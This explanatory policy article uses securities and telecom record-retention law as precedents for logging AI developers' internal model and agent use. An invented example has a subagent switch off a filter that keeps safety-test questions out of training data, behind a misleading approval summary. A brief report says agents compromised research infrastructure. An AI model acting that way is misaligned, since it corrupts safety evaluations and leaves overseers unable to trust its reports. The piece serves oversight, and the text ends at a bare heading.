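# Record-retention rules in securities and telecom law as precedents for logs of internal AI use

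## What would a retention rule for internal AI use make a developer keep?

A retention mandate is a legal duty to keep specified records for a specified time, whether or not anyone has asked for them. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposes this duty on broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. In the European Union, the Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' calls and connections, until the EU's top court struck it down in 2014. The reasoning behind both was much the same. Some wrongdoing comes to light months or years later, when the only good evidence may be records that a company had no reason of its own to keep.

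Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, now raise a similar problem because they use their strongest models internally, often before anyone outside the company can try them. A retention rule for this internal use would require developers to keep a usage log, a time-ordered record of calls to a model. The log would show who or what made each call, which model and permissions were used, what the caller asked for and what the model did.

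### What counts as internal use

Internal use is use of an AI model by its developer's staff, contractors or software agents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) define "internal deployment" in nearly the same way, as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Unreleased models are the obvious case. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters, so the same model can be both a product and an internal system.

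Much of this use now involves agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a code editor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and agents start subagents. Agents write research code, sort out technical faults and monitor training runs. They do very little high-level planning, and people still steer them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

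Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's November figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Agents that do this much work and get much of it wrong will leave errors for somebody to trace later.

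Internal use extends well beyond the research staff. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, Codex, the company's coding agent, now produces more than 85% of the text that AI models generate for its average lawyer or recruiter. OpenAI's *Inside our in house data agent* describes another agent that answers employees' plain-language questions from company data. Training and evaluation runs are also internal use, though often no person types anything during them because one program sends the model tasks in bulk and another grades the results. A log limited to employees' chats would omit all of these uses.

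### Why outsiders see so little of it

Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation. Customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of this information, so regulators cannot work out for themselves which systems a company runs, what the systems can do or what the company does with them. Regulators have to rely on what the company decides to release.

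They also describe a circular problem in the law. An authority normally establishes that an activity falls under its powers and then compels disclosure. With internal systems, the authority cannot yet demand the facts that would establish those powers (how much computing went into training, what the model can do, whether staff already rely on it). Their strongest example is a bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which developers would hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The AI statutes already in force in some places call for summaries of internal risk, but the authority receiving a summary cannot independently check it.

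The systems that outsiders cannot see are also the least restricted. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may give them access to training infrastructure and company code that no customer's model would get. Staff also use models before the public can, and some models may never be released. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch.

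Kwon and Casper compared legal texts and did not measure what regulators know. They wrote in January 2026, before OpenAI published the figures above, which narrow the gap a little. OpenAI even disclosed that it had shut down part of its training system after finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But the company chose what to count and when to publish, and outsiders can't learn from totals what a particular agent did at a particular time.

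### A log entry, field by field

The following case is invented. On 3 March 2026, at 09:10, an engineer at an AI developer asks a coding agent to speed up the preparation of training data for a new model. The agent works for nine hours, starts several subagents and makes dozens of small changes. At 14:32 a subagent changes the training configuration to turn off a filter that keeps the company's own safety-test questions out of the training data. Loading gets faster, a short test run passes, and nobody looks at the change again. In early November, a tester notices that the finished model repeats the expected answers to several safety questions word for word. Its good safety scores are now weak evidence that it is safe, and the company has already used it to help build two other models.

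In a usage log, the entry for that change might look like this:

| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:32:09 UTC |
| Session and step | Session 5517, step 412, following from step 398 |
| Person | Engineer 204, who set the task at 09:10 |
| Agent | Subagent 3 of the coding agent |
| Model version | Unreleased model, snapshot of 27 February; agent software 6.1 |
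| Permissions | May edit data-loading settings and start short test runs; may not launch full training runs; valid until 20:00 |
| Prompt | From the main agent: find the slowest step in data loading and fix it |
| Material read | Data-loading code; timing report |
| Output | The test-question filter takes 40% of loading time; switching it off is the quickest fix |
| Tool call | Edit the training configuration: test-question filter from "on" to "off" |
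| Result | File saved; short test run passed |
| Approval | Engineer 204, 14:31:40, on seeing the summary "speeds up data loading" |

Most of these fields appear in recent technical proposals. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) prints a sample entry for a single tool call that links the session, the user, the model version, the agent's plan and the permission it relied on. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) records the identity an action runs under separately from the identity of the person who approved it, and also logs refused attempts. The approval field in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) includes the text the approver saw. That text matters in the invented case because the engineer agreed to a faster loader and may never have learned that it meant losing a safety filter.

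A small omission can make an entry useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that lists seven minimum audit fields. They include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a message. Under that minimum, the entry above would record an edit to a configuration file but not which setting changed.

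The proposals differ on whether logs should include the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs that capture it, including rejected plans. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out, partly because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and partly because a model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. That last reason doesn't apply when a developer logs its own model.

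Metadata are the facts about a call: its time, the person and agent behind it, the model version and the permissions. Content is what passed through the call, here the prompt, the material read, the output and the details of the edit. A telephone bill, for example, contains only metadata, while a recording of the conversation is content.

### What an investigator would need to find

In November the investigator has to work backwards from a damaged model. The configuration file's history may show the date of the change and the account that made it. But if the agent was working under the engineer's account, that history contains only the engineer's name. The investigator then needs the usage log to learn that a subagent made the edit, on whose instruction and with what permissions at the time.

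The cause is harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such incidents into flaws in how the developer built the system, circumstances of the particular task, and errors in how the agent observed, understood or decided. The engineer may have asked for speed at any cost, or a file the agent read may have contained a planted instruction. The agent may also have misread what the filter was for, or understood and switched it off anyway. Records of prompts and outside material help to test the first two explanations, and records of the model's reasoning and actions help to test all of them. Even a complete record may leave the cause uncertain because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

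The investigator would also need to know how far the damage went, which one entry can't show. They would want all nine hours as one connected sequence, subagents included, to see whether other changes went wrong in the same way. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a method as covering a whole execution only if it links the separate steps together, and treats messages and handoffs between agents as a further level. The list of training runs that later used the altered file would have to come from other company records.

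Some of what the investigator needs is not in the usage log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for every model version and, in severe cases, give investigators access to the same version in the same software environment so that they can re-run the incident. The invented developer would therefore need to have kept the snapshot of 27 February. Continuous logging, one of several options Kwon and Casper sketch, would cover system modifications, capability evaluations and incident reports. Such records might well show that the filter was turned off, but not necessarily what led the agent to turn it off.

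### Keeping, reporting, inspecting, preserving

A duty to keep such records is easy to confuse with other duties, such as reporting and inspection. American securities law treats the three separately within section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under that section, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, broker-dealers and other market firms must "make and keep for prescribed periods" the records that the SEC specifies. Because firms must make the records as well as keep them, a firm cannot excuse an empty archive by saying that it never wrote anything down.

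The same firms must also make the reports that the SEC prescribes. In a report, a company selects from what it knows at the time and describes it in its own words. Delaney and colleagues likewise ask developers to write a risk report whenever they put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. Such reports can alert an authority early to known dangers. But in the invented case, a report written in April would not have mentioned the filter, because nobody had noticed it.

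Section 17 lets the SEC conduct reasonable examinations of all these firms' records at any time. Unless a regulator had a similar power, an AI developer could keep perfect logs for years and never show them to anyone.

A preservation order tells a company to stop deleting specific data it already holds, and is issued only once the data are needed for an investigation or lawsuit. In EU debates this is usually called "quick freeze". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to its Convention on Cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, distinguishes preservation, which protects stored data from loss or change, from retention, which stores data as a system generates them and keeps them into the future. Under the convention, an order covers specified data for up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals. The police need a further legal step to obtain the data, and the company can often keep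 using them while the order is in force.

A preservation order cannot recover what a company has already deleted. Suppose the hypothetical developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the default that Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 for Anthropic's stored inputs and outputs. An order served in November would come seven months after the deletion. The Council of Europe's *Data retention in the States Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020) therefore treats retention duties and preservation orders as complements. A retention duty makes it more likely that the data still exist, and a preservation order can keep the relevant part past the date on which the company would otherwise delete it.

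### Period, format and limits

One of the three choices in drafting a retention mandate for internal AI use is the period, which covers how long the developer must keep an entry and when that time starts to run. In the invented case, any period under eight months is useless, and counting from the day the company retired the model would produce a very different result from counting from 3 March.

Format covers how the developer stores the log, whether investigators can search it, and whether they can verify that it is unaltered. The engineer who approved the change and the company both have an interest in what the approval field contains. An agent with wide permissions might also be able to access the log.

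The rule's limits determine whose use the log covers, which fields it holds and who may read it. A recruiter's chat about a job applicant and the subagent's edit are both internal use, and anyone drafting a mandate has to treat them alike or explain why not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold whole tasks, intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes keeping the record minimal enough to protect privacy and matching access and retention to the needs of each kind of reader. An auditor would see policy versions and permissions, while a person affected by an agent's action would see only the part that concerns them.

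## How does SEC Rule 17a-4 make brokers keep their records?

The SEC regulates broker-dealers' record-keeping through two companion rules, which it adopted in 1940 and has amended since. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them, adds other business documents that firms write or receive, and governs storage and inspection. Any prudent person in the business would keep most of these records anyway, according to the SEC's formal justification for the requirements, *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). The rules made the records uniform and stopped firms from choosing when to discard them. The SEC argues that without Rule 17a-4, it could not tell whether a firm that chose to keep no records was obeying the rules against fraud and market manipulation.

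### Records to make and records to keep

The first record that Rule 17a-3 requires is the blotter, a daily list of every purchase and sale, every delivery of securities, and all cash paid in or out. The rule, titled *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the government's online eCFR, also requires ledgers of the firm's own assets and debts, a ledger for each customer's account, a record of where the firm holds each security, and copies of the confirmations it sends to customers.

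The order memorandum comes closest to an entry in a usage log. A firm must write one for every order to buy or sell a security, even if the trade never happens. The firm records the terms of the order, any change or cancellation, the account, the time it received the order, the time it sent the order to the market and the price. It also records the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the firm's electronic system has no field for that other person, the firm must be able to produce a separate record identifying them. If the broker chose the trade under a general authority from the customer, the firm must note this on the memorandum. An investigator can therefore find out who gave an instruction, who carried it out and on what authority, which is much of what the investigator of the disabled safety filter wanted to know.

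Rule 17a-4 covers all of this and also bank statements, written agreements, internal audit papers and messages. The duty is weaker for these additional documents, because a firm must keep them only if they exist. Neither rule requires a trader to write down a conversation, so if two colleagues settle something in a corridor, the firm has no record to keep. Similarly, broker-dealers that also register as dealers in security-based swaps (contracts whose value depends on a security, such as a company's bonds) must keep recordings of calls about that business, but the SEC confirms that this covers only calls they chose to record. EU rules, by contrast, require investment firms to record certain calls.

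### How long each record lasts

The periods in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the current text of Rule 17a-4, vary with the kind of record. The main ones are these:

| Record | Minimum period | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| Blotters, general ledgers, customer account ledgers, record of securities positions | 6 years, the first 2 in an easily accessible place | When the firm makes the record |
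| Order memoranda, confirmations, bank statements, business communications | 3 years, the first 2 in an easily accessible place | When the firm makes, sends or receives the record |
| Terms on which a customer opened and held an account | 6 years | When the account closes |
| Customer's personal and financial details | 6 years | When the account closes or the details change, whichever is earlier |
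| Employees' job applications and work histories | 3 years | When the employee's connection with the firm ends |
| Compliance and supervision manuals, including old versions | 3 years | When the firm stops using the manual |
| Reports checking customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months | When the firm generates the report |
| Founding documents, minute books, stock certificate books, registration forms | Life of the firm and of any successor | No end date while the firm or a successor exists |

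These retention periods are minimums. Rule 17a-4 never requires a firm to delete anything, and a firm that leaves the business must still keep its records until the periods end. The SEC says it requires more than three years for some records because regulators' budgets let them examine firms and their offices only occasionally, and the records have to last from one examination to the next. Founding documents stay relevant for as long as the firm exists.

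When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. The three-year period for a supervision manual starts when the firm stops using it, so a firm that uses the same manual for twelve years might have to keep it for fifteen. This makes sense because the manual governs many decisions, and an investigator looking at any of them will want to read it. The period for a message starts on the day somebody sends it, since the message is mostly evidence about that day.

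The rule does not define an "easily accessible place". *Records to Be Preserved by Certain Exchange Members, Brokers and Dealers* (2014), an interpretation from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, allows records that originated in a branch office to stay there if the firm agrees to send them to its main office on request. This suggests that the phrase originally addressed the physical location of records. The distinction between easily accessible records and others matters much less for electronic records, because a separate paragraph of the rule requires firms to produce anything in an electronic system immediately, whatever its age.

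A firm need not store its reports on unusual activity if it can promptly generate them again when a regulator asks. If the firm changed its software in the previous eighteen months and can no longer produce the old format, it may run the old data through the new system and attach an explanation of each change that affected the report. If it cannot reproduce the report at all, it must hand over the settings it used at the time. An AI developer that hoped to re-run an agent instead of storing its output would face the same difficulty whenever it replaced a model.

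### "Relating to its business as such"

The paragraph on messages is the part of Rule 17a-4 that most resembles a duty to log everyday work. It requires the firm to keep "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent", including internal ones, if they relate to "its business as such". The firm must also keep any approvals of those communications.

Whether a broker must keep a message depends on its subject. The rule covers a letter about a customer's order, as well as an e-mail, a chat message or a text sent from the trader's own phone. Firms can automatically archive what passes through their own systems, but someone has to add a text from a private phone. Firms later paid heavy penalties over such off-channel communications. The rule also covers sales scripts and any communications with the public that FINRA or another self-regulatory body regulates.

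The rule does not cover a trader's messages about dinner plans or conversations that nobody recorded. On the natural reading of "received" and "sent", it also does not cover drafts that were never sent, so an investigator may see what a trader told a customer but not the franker version the trader deleted first.

Many messages are neither clearly business nor clearly personal. The rule clarifies "business as such" only by adding that the phrase includes security-based swap activity. A trader's complaint to a colleague about her bonus is probably a personnel matter. If she adds that her manager promised a larger bonus for pushing a particular fund, the message becomes evidence of how the firm treats its customers. Software cannot sort such cases reliably, and a mistake could break the rule. A cautious firm therefore has good reason to archive everything on its business systems, including personal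 messages, which is more than the law requires.

### From write-once discs to audit trails

When the SEC adopted its rules for electronic storage in 1997, it required brokers to keep electronic records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", known as WORM (write once, read many) storage. It did so because a firm can edit an ordinary computer file without leaving the signs of tampering that paper usually shows, and records that a firm can secretly change are weak evidence.

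The SEC meant the 1997 text to favour no particular technology, but later acknowledged that optical discs had shaped it (SEC, 2022). A laser marks a write-once disc permanently, so a computer can read the data repeatedly but cannot overwrite it. Firms had to give each disc a serial number and date its retention period, which tied a set of records to a particular disc. A firm that wanted to use anything other than optical discs had to give 90 days' notice to its examining authority, the self-regulatory body that inspects it.

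In 2003 the SEC accepted that a system could meet the requirement without a special disc if integrated hardware and software codes prevented anyone from overwriting or erasing a record during its retention period. In 2019 it accepted software alone. Such software typically attaches an expiry date to each file and blocks any change or deletion before then. This made WORM storage possible on ordinary drives, but its reliability now depended on the code and the people who administered it.

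Firms still disliked the WORM requirement. Their everyday systems change with every trade, so many firms copied records into a second, locked system used only for compliance. In a 2017 petition, industry associations called WORM systems "costly, outmoded, and inefficient". The law firm Davis Polk noted that broker-dealers had long thought WORM records brought little benefit. The fund company Fidelity told the SEC that examiners usually asked for data from the working systems because WORM records were hard to search, and the SEC conceded that its staff rarely requested the locked copy. Staff did request it when they suspected that someone had altered a record. The locked copy exists for those cases, so it would be useful even if nobody opened it in most years.

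The 2022 amendments kept WORM storage and added the audit-trail alternative. A firm may now keep its records in the editable system it works with, so long as that system maintains a complete, time-stamped trail for the whole retention period. The trail must include:

1. all modifications and deletions of the record or any part of it;
2. the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
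3. the identity of the individual who took the action, "if applicable";
4. any other information the system needs to keep the record secure, authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original after a change or deletion.

Suppose an employee tries to change the price in a stored order memorandum from $41.20 to $41.02. A WORM system would block the edit. Under the audit-trail alternative, the system may allow it but must preserve the old price, the time of the change and an identifier for the employee, so that the firm can show an examiner the original.

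The petitioners had wanted a looser standard, like that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator of futures markets, which since 2017 has required "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC rejected this standard because it describes how a system should be designed but not what the system has to achieve. The SEC also doubted that the standard would add anything, since a firm that can't produce its records already violates the duty to preserve them. Under the audit-trail alternative, an examiner can test whether the system can produce the original of a changed record. In the SEC's view, this protects records as well as WORM storage does and lets firms choose the technology.

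However, the test works only for changes made through the system. An administrator who can edit both the underlying database and the trail might leave nothing for the examiner to find. The rule requires the trail to be complete and secure but does not specify who inside the firm may control it or how an outsider could detect a gap. Cryptographic logs are meant to address this problem.

The SEC made two changes to its proposal that also affect what an audit trail contains. The proposal would have required the identity of the individual behind every action. A compliance company objected that the actor is often an automated process, and that some systems record an identifier instead of a name. In the final text, the SEC accepted identifiers and added "if applicable" to the identity requirement. An automated change must still have a date and time, but the firm doesn't have to name a person behind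 it. This exception is minor for a brokerage, but at an AI developer, where agents make a large share of the changes, it could leave many of the entries an investigator most needed without a name.

The SEC also dropped a requirement to re-create "interim iterations" of a record. The audit trail covers the final record that Rule 17a-3 or 17a-4 requires, not drafts. For instance, a firm's computers may update the day's trading data thousands of times, but Rule 17a-3 requires a daily blotter, so the trail applies to the blotter and not to each update. Anyone borrowing the audit-trail alternative for another industry would first have to define what counts as a finished record.

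Firms can mix the two formats. The SEC suggested that WORM storage may suit e-mails, which have no reason to change once sent, while account and trading data can stay in editable systems. A firm that uses WORM storage needs a separate audit system to account for what it puts into the archive and for any changes, and must keep the audit results as long as the records. With either format, the storage system must automatically verify that it has captured records completely and accurately, because a firm could otherwise preserve a file that was wrong from the start.

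An audit-trail system appears to be much cheaper to maintain than a WORM system. The SEC estimates that a WORM system costs $1.2 million a year to maintain, while an audit-trail system costs $120,000 for a large firm and $12,000 for a small one. But the WORM figure comes from the 2017 petition, whose sponsors wanted to end the WORM requirement. The SEC also expected most of the 2,496 smaller firms to keep using WORM storage, microfilm or paper.

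### How examiners get the records

A regulator needs to be able to obtain records even from a firm that is slow, hostile or bankrupt. Rule 17a-4 first requires the firm itself to promptly give the SEC legible, true, complete and current copies of any record it must keep. If the SEC asks, the firm must provide an electronic record and its audit trail in a "reasonably usable electronic format". The firm must also maintain up-to-date information that an examiner needs to locate a record, such as an index, and provide it on request.

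One compliance company argued that a system should have to produce either a version people can read or one computers can use, because requiring both would add cost. The SEC insisted on both. A printed copy of a huge spreadsheet could needlessly delay an investigation, while an examiner who wants one policy manual may prefer to read it. The SEC declined to list acceptable formats because any list would go out of date, but it described a usable format as a common one that works with widely used systems.

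Firms must also have a backup, which can be a second record-keeping system or another method that gives at least as much access to the records if the main system fails. Before 2022, they had to store a second copy of every record. The SEC mentioned keeping the hardware in different geographic locations as one way to survive a natural disaster or power cut, but did not require it.

In case a firm fails to produce a record, the rule requires someone other than the ordinary compliance staff to have access to the records and sign a promise to help regulators retrieve them. Until 2022 this had to be an outside party. The SEC proposed replacing the outsider with a senior officer of the firm, after the industry complained that giving another company access to its systems and client data created a security risk. Some of the outside companies objected, including NCC Group, which argued that a firm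 has a reason to cooperate from the start if regulators can get the records without the firm's help. NCC Group had a commercial interest in keeping the requirement, but its argument is good because an officer who works for the firm may have the same motive for delay as everyone else there.

The final rule lets firms choose either a designated executive officer or a designated third party to sign an undertaking. The signer promises to give regulators the information they need to download records and, if the firm fails to download a record, to take reasonable steps to download it for them. The firm files the undertaking with its examining authority, which for most broker-dealers is FINRA. A designated executive officer must belong to senior management and be able to provide the records, personally or through a specialist on the staff. The officer may appoint up to two deputies and three specialists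 in writing but remains responsible for the undertaking. A designated third party must have no affiliation with the firm.

Industry representatives said that no senior person in a large firm could know every password and every place records might be. The SEC replied that the officer could rely on specialists for passwords, but that the firm should already have documents showing where it stores its records. The requirement therefore makes a senior manager accountable for a list of storage locations that might otherwise not exist.

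Companies that store brokers' records must give a separate undertaking, which dates from 1977. Some brokers in financial trouble could not get their own records back because an outside data processor refused to release them until its fees were paid. The SEC responded by requiring any company that held a broker's records to declare that the records belonged to the broker, surrender them on request, and let the SEC examine them and have copies.

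Cloud companies said that they could not honour this promise because their customers often encrypt the files, so the provider has the data but cannot read them. Since 2022, a cloud provider has been able to sign an alternative undertaking if the broker can regularly reach its records without the provider's help. The provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises to facilitate the SEC's access "within its ability" and not to block it. It makes the same promise to a trustee who takes over a failed broker. If the broker refuses to give up the encryption key, however, the provider may have nothing readable to offer, and the SEC would then depend on the firm, its designated officer or the outside party.

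A broker that hires a provider to store its records is still responsible for keeping them. FINRA staff found contracts that allowed providers to delete a broker's records if the broker stopped paying. The SEC said such terms are inconsistent with Rule 17a-4. If a provider deletes records early, the broker has broken the rule, and the provider might also be liable for helping to cause the violation.

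Examiners from the SEC, the states and the self-regulatory bodies can inspect the records, but the SEC generally does not publish what it learns from them, subject to freedom-of-information law.

### One message, from sending to deletion

In a hypothetical example, a trader uses their firm's chat system at 10:15 on 6 April 2026 to offer a pension fund 50,000 shares at $41.20 each, adding that the fund "can't lose on this one". The fund accepts at 10:22.

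The chat system copies both messages to a WORM archive, and the archive checks that it has stored them correctly. The acceptance is also an order, so the firm writes a memorandum with the order's terms, the time and the people involved. That evening the firm enters the purchase on its blotter, so one conversation has produced records with two different retention periods.

The duty to read the trader's message comes from FINRA's rules on supervision, not from Rule 17a-4. The next morning, software at the invented firm flags the phrase "can't lose", and a supervisor reads the exchange and e-mails the trader to ask what he meant. Her e-mail is an internal communication about the firm's business, so the firm must keep it for three years too. The firm must also keep the manual containing her instructions for handling such a promise until three years after it stops using it. Someone who later doubts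 that she did enough can compare her response with those instructions.

In February 2028 an SEC examiner asks the firm for a searchable copy of all the trader's messages to the fund. The firm exports them from the system its staff use every day. The phrase about not losing is missing from the export, although the supervisor's e-mail quotes it. The examiner then asks for the WORM copy, which still has the original words. If the firm had kept its messages under the audit-trail alternative, the examiner could have asked for the trail and looked for the edit, when it was made and who made it.

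If the examiner had not come, the two years of easy access would have ended on 6 April 2028 and the three-year retention period on 6 April 2029. After that, the firm could delete the message unless an investigation or lawsuit required it to keep the message longer. The firm must keep the blotter entry until April 2032. If the fund complained between April 2029 and April 2032 that the trader had misled it, the firm could still prove the price and date of the trade, but perhaps not what the trader had promised.

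### The hours it takes

The latest official estimate of the work involved is in the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), a Federal Register notice of 4 December. The SEC estimates that the 3,298 active broker-dealers each spend an average of 254 hours a year on the basic work of preserving records, a little over six weeks of one person's working time. The total for the industry is 4,772,698 hours a year.

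About 3.93 million hours of that total, or 82%, come from a single provision on records of the information that firms collect from retail customers or give to them, which has little to do with archiving messages or trades. According to the SEC, the provision applies to 2,424 firms and takes each of them another 1,623 hours a year. An AI developer logging its own staff and agents would have no equivalent of these customer files, so the 254-hour figure is more relevant. But that figure is an average over firms of very different sizes, and it excludes the work of creating the records, which the SEC counts under Rule 17a-3 and other rules.

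The notice is less reliable on cost. The SEC estimates that the work costs $699 million a year, based on 9,983,015 hours at $78 an hour for a compliance clerk. Those figures actually multiply to about $779 million, and the hours are more than twice the notice's own total of 4,772,698. Using that total, the cost would be about $372 million. The SEC separately estimates that the average firm spends $5,000 a year on storage, or $16.5 million across the industry, so by its own figures staff time costs far more than storage.

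## What happened when regulators enforced the broker rules?

American regulators have brought two main waves of cases against firms that failed to keep messages. In the early 2000s, they fined brokers that had lost or discarded their staff's e-mails. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the SEC penalised about a hundred firms whose staff did business in text messages that the firms did not archive.

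### E-mails on reused tapes

On 3 December 2002, the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, a forerunner of FINRA, fined five firms $1.65 million each. The firms were Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray. According to the SEC (2002), some of them copied e-mails to back-up tapes for disaster recovery and then reused the tapes, often within a year, although Rule 17a-4 required firms to keep the e-mails for three years. Some relied on employees to save messages on their own computers but had no system to ensure that they did, and some computers were wiped when their users left the firm. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

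The regulators discovered all this while investigating whether the banks' stock analysts were shaping their recommendations to help the banks win investment-banking business. As the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, the banks failed to produce documents about how they rated companies and paid their analysts.

UBS Securities paid $2.1 million in 2005 for a similar failure. During an inquiry, the firm could not find usable back-up tapes covering everyone whose e-mail regulators wanted over a two-year period (eDiscovery Law, *UBS Securities to Pay $2.1 Million in Penalties and Fines*, 2005). Morgan Stanley, one of the original five, agreed in 2006 to pay $15 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to produce tens of thousands of e-mails in two investigations.

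### What the surviving e-mails proved

The same inquiry into analysts showed that archived e-mails can be strong evidence. Regulators and state prosecutors found messages in which analysts privately disparaged stocks they were promoting to the public. Government Technology reported that Merrill Lynch paid $100 million to settle an investigation by New York State, whose attorney general had found incriminating e-mails by Henry Blodget, the firm's former internet analyst. In April 2003, ten firms agreed to pay $875 million over research that regulators said was not based on fair dealing and good faith. The Congressional Research Service divides that sum into $387.5 million in penalties and $487.5 million in gains the firms had to give up. The ten included four of the five firms fined over lost e-mails the previous December.

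Trading records alone could hardly have made this case, because an analyst who recommends a stock that then collapses may just have been wrong. An e-mail from the same period calling the stock worthless is evidence that the analyst did not believe the recommendation. Investigators of the disabled safety filter would want logs that include content for the same reason.

Such cases cannot show whether archives deter misconduct, because investigators see only the incriminating messages that people wrote, not what they decided against writing or said in person instead. An archive could contain few incriminating messages because it made everyone honest or because it drove dishonest traders to their private phones. A proper test would compare misconduct at firms with and without archives, but misconduct is much harder to detect at firms without them.

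### The off-channel campaign

By 2021 firms were archiving their e-mail, but much of their business had moved to WhatsApp, text messages and other off-channel communications. JPMorgan's brokerage was the first to settle, in December 2021. It admitted widespread record-keeping failures and paid $125 million (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). The SEC, then under Gary Gensler, later settled in batches with other brokers, investment advisers and credit-rating agencies.

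Senior people were often among those texting. The SEC found that executives and heads of rating groups at Kroll's rating agency had exchanged numerous texts about credit ratings since at least January 2020, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025). Texting was harder to control because the people responsible for enforcing the ban were breaking it.

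A text on a private phone leaves no trace in the firm's archive, so someone has to discover the gap another way. In 2021, while answering an SEC subpoena about somebody else, the investment adviser Atom Investors found that it had not kept some of the messages the subpoena covered. It told the SEC. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) reports that the SEC imposed no penalty and, for the only time in the campaign up to then, did not require an admission.

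Other firms did have to admit violations. In August 2024, 26 firms admitted conduct that broke the record-keeping rules and agreed to pay a combined $392.75 million, according to Global Relay's *Widespread recordkeeping failures*. Ameriprise, LPL Financial and Raymond James each agreed to a $50 million penalty that year, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025) reported. The admissions covered the firms' failure to keep employees' business messages, not fraud or harm to customers.

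Besides imposing penalties, most settlements required firms to take steps such as hiring a compliance consultant for two years and reporting how they had disciplined employees. An SEC order to take such steps automatically disqualifies a broker from FINRA membership, which it needs to stay in business. The broker must then apply to remain a member and accept closer, more expensive supervision.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Gensler left, the SEC settled with twelve more firms for $63.1 million on easier terms. A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms* (2025) suggested that the terms may have been easier because these firms had already made many of the changes the SEC wanted. Firms that had settled earlier asked for the same terms, and in April 2025 the SEC refused by two votes to one. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because the SEC had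 not explained why it treated firms differently for the same violation. One of the firms, Apex Clearing, challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, and lost. The court held in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that a better deal for later firms was not the kind of changed circumstance that justifies reopening a settlement.

### How many firms, and how much money?

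Published totals for the campaign differ, mainly because some count firms and others count legal actions. One action can cover several firms. In November 2024, the SEC (2024) reported charges against more than 100 firms and more than $2 billion in penalties since December 2021. A later SEC statement, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), gives 95 actions and $2.3 billion since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counts nine off-channel actions in January 2025, when the SEC announced settlements with twelve firms.

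The later dollar figure also covers a longer period. It includes $71 million from early fiscal year 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*, and the January settlements account for most of that.

Two sources give lower figures. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025) reports 77 firms for 2021 to 2024, which may cover only FINRA members, the article's subject. *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, puts the penalties at over $1.1 billion from 2022 onwards, which is less than half the SEC's total and close to the amount from a single batch of settlements in September 2022. The best summary is therefore 95 actions against somewhat more than 100 firms, with $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action.

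### Should a firm pay for missing messages if nobody proves harm?

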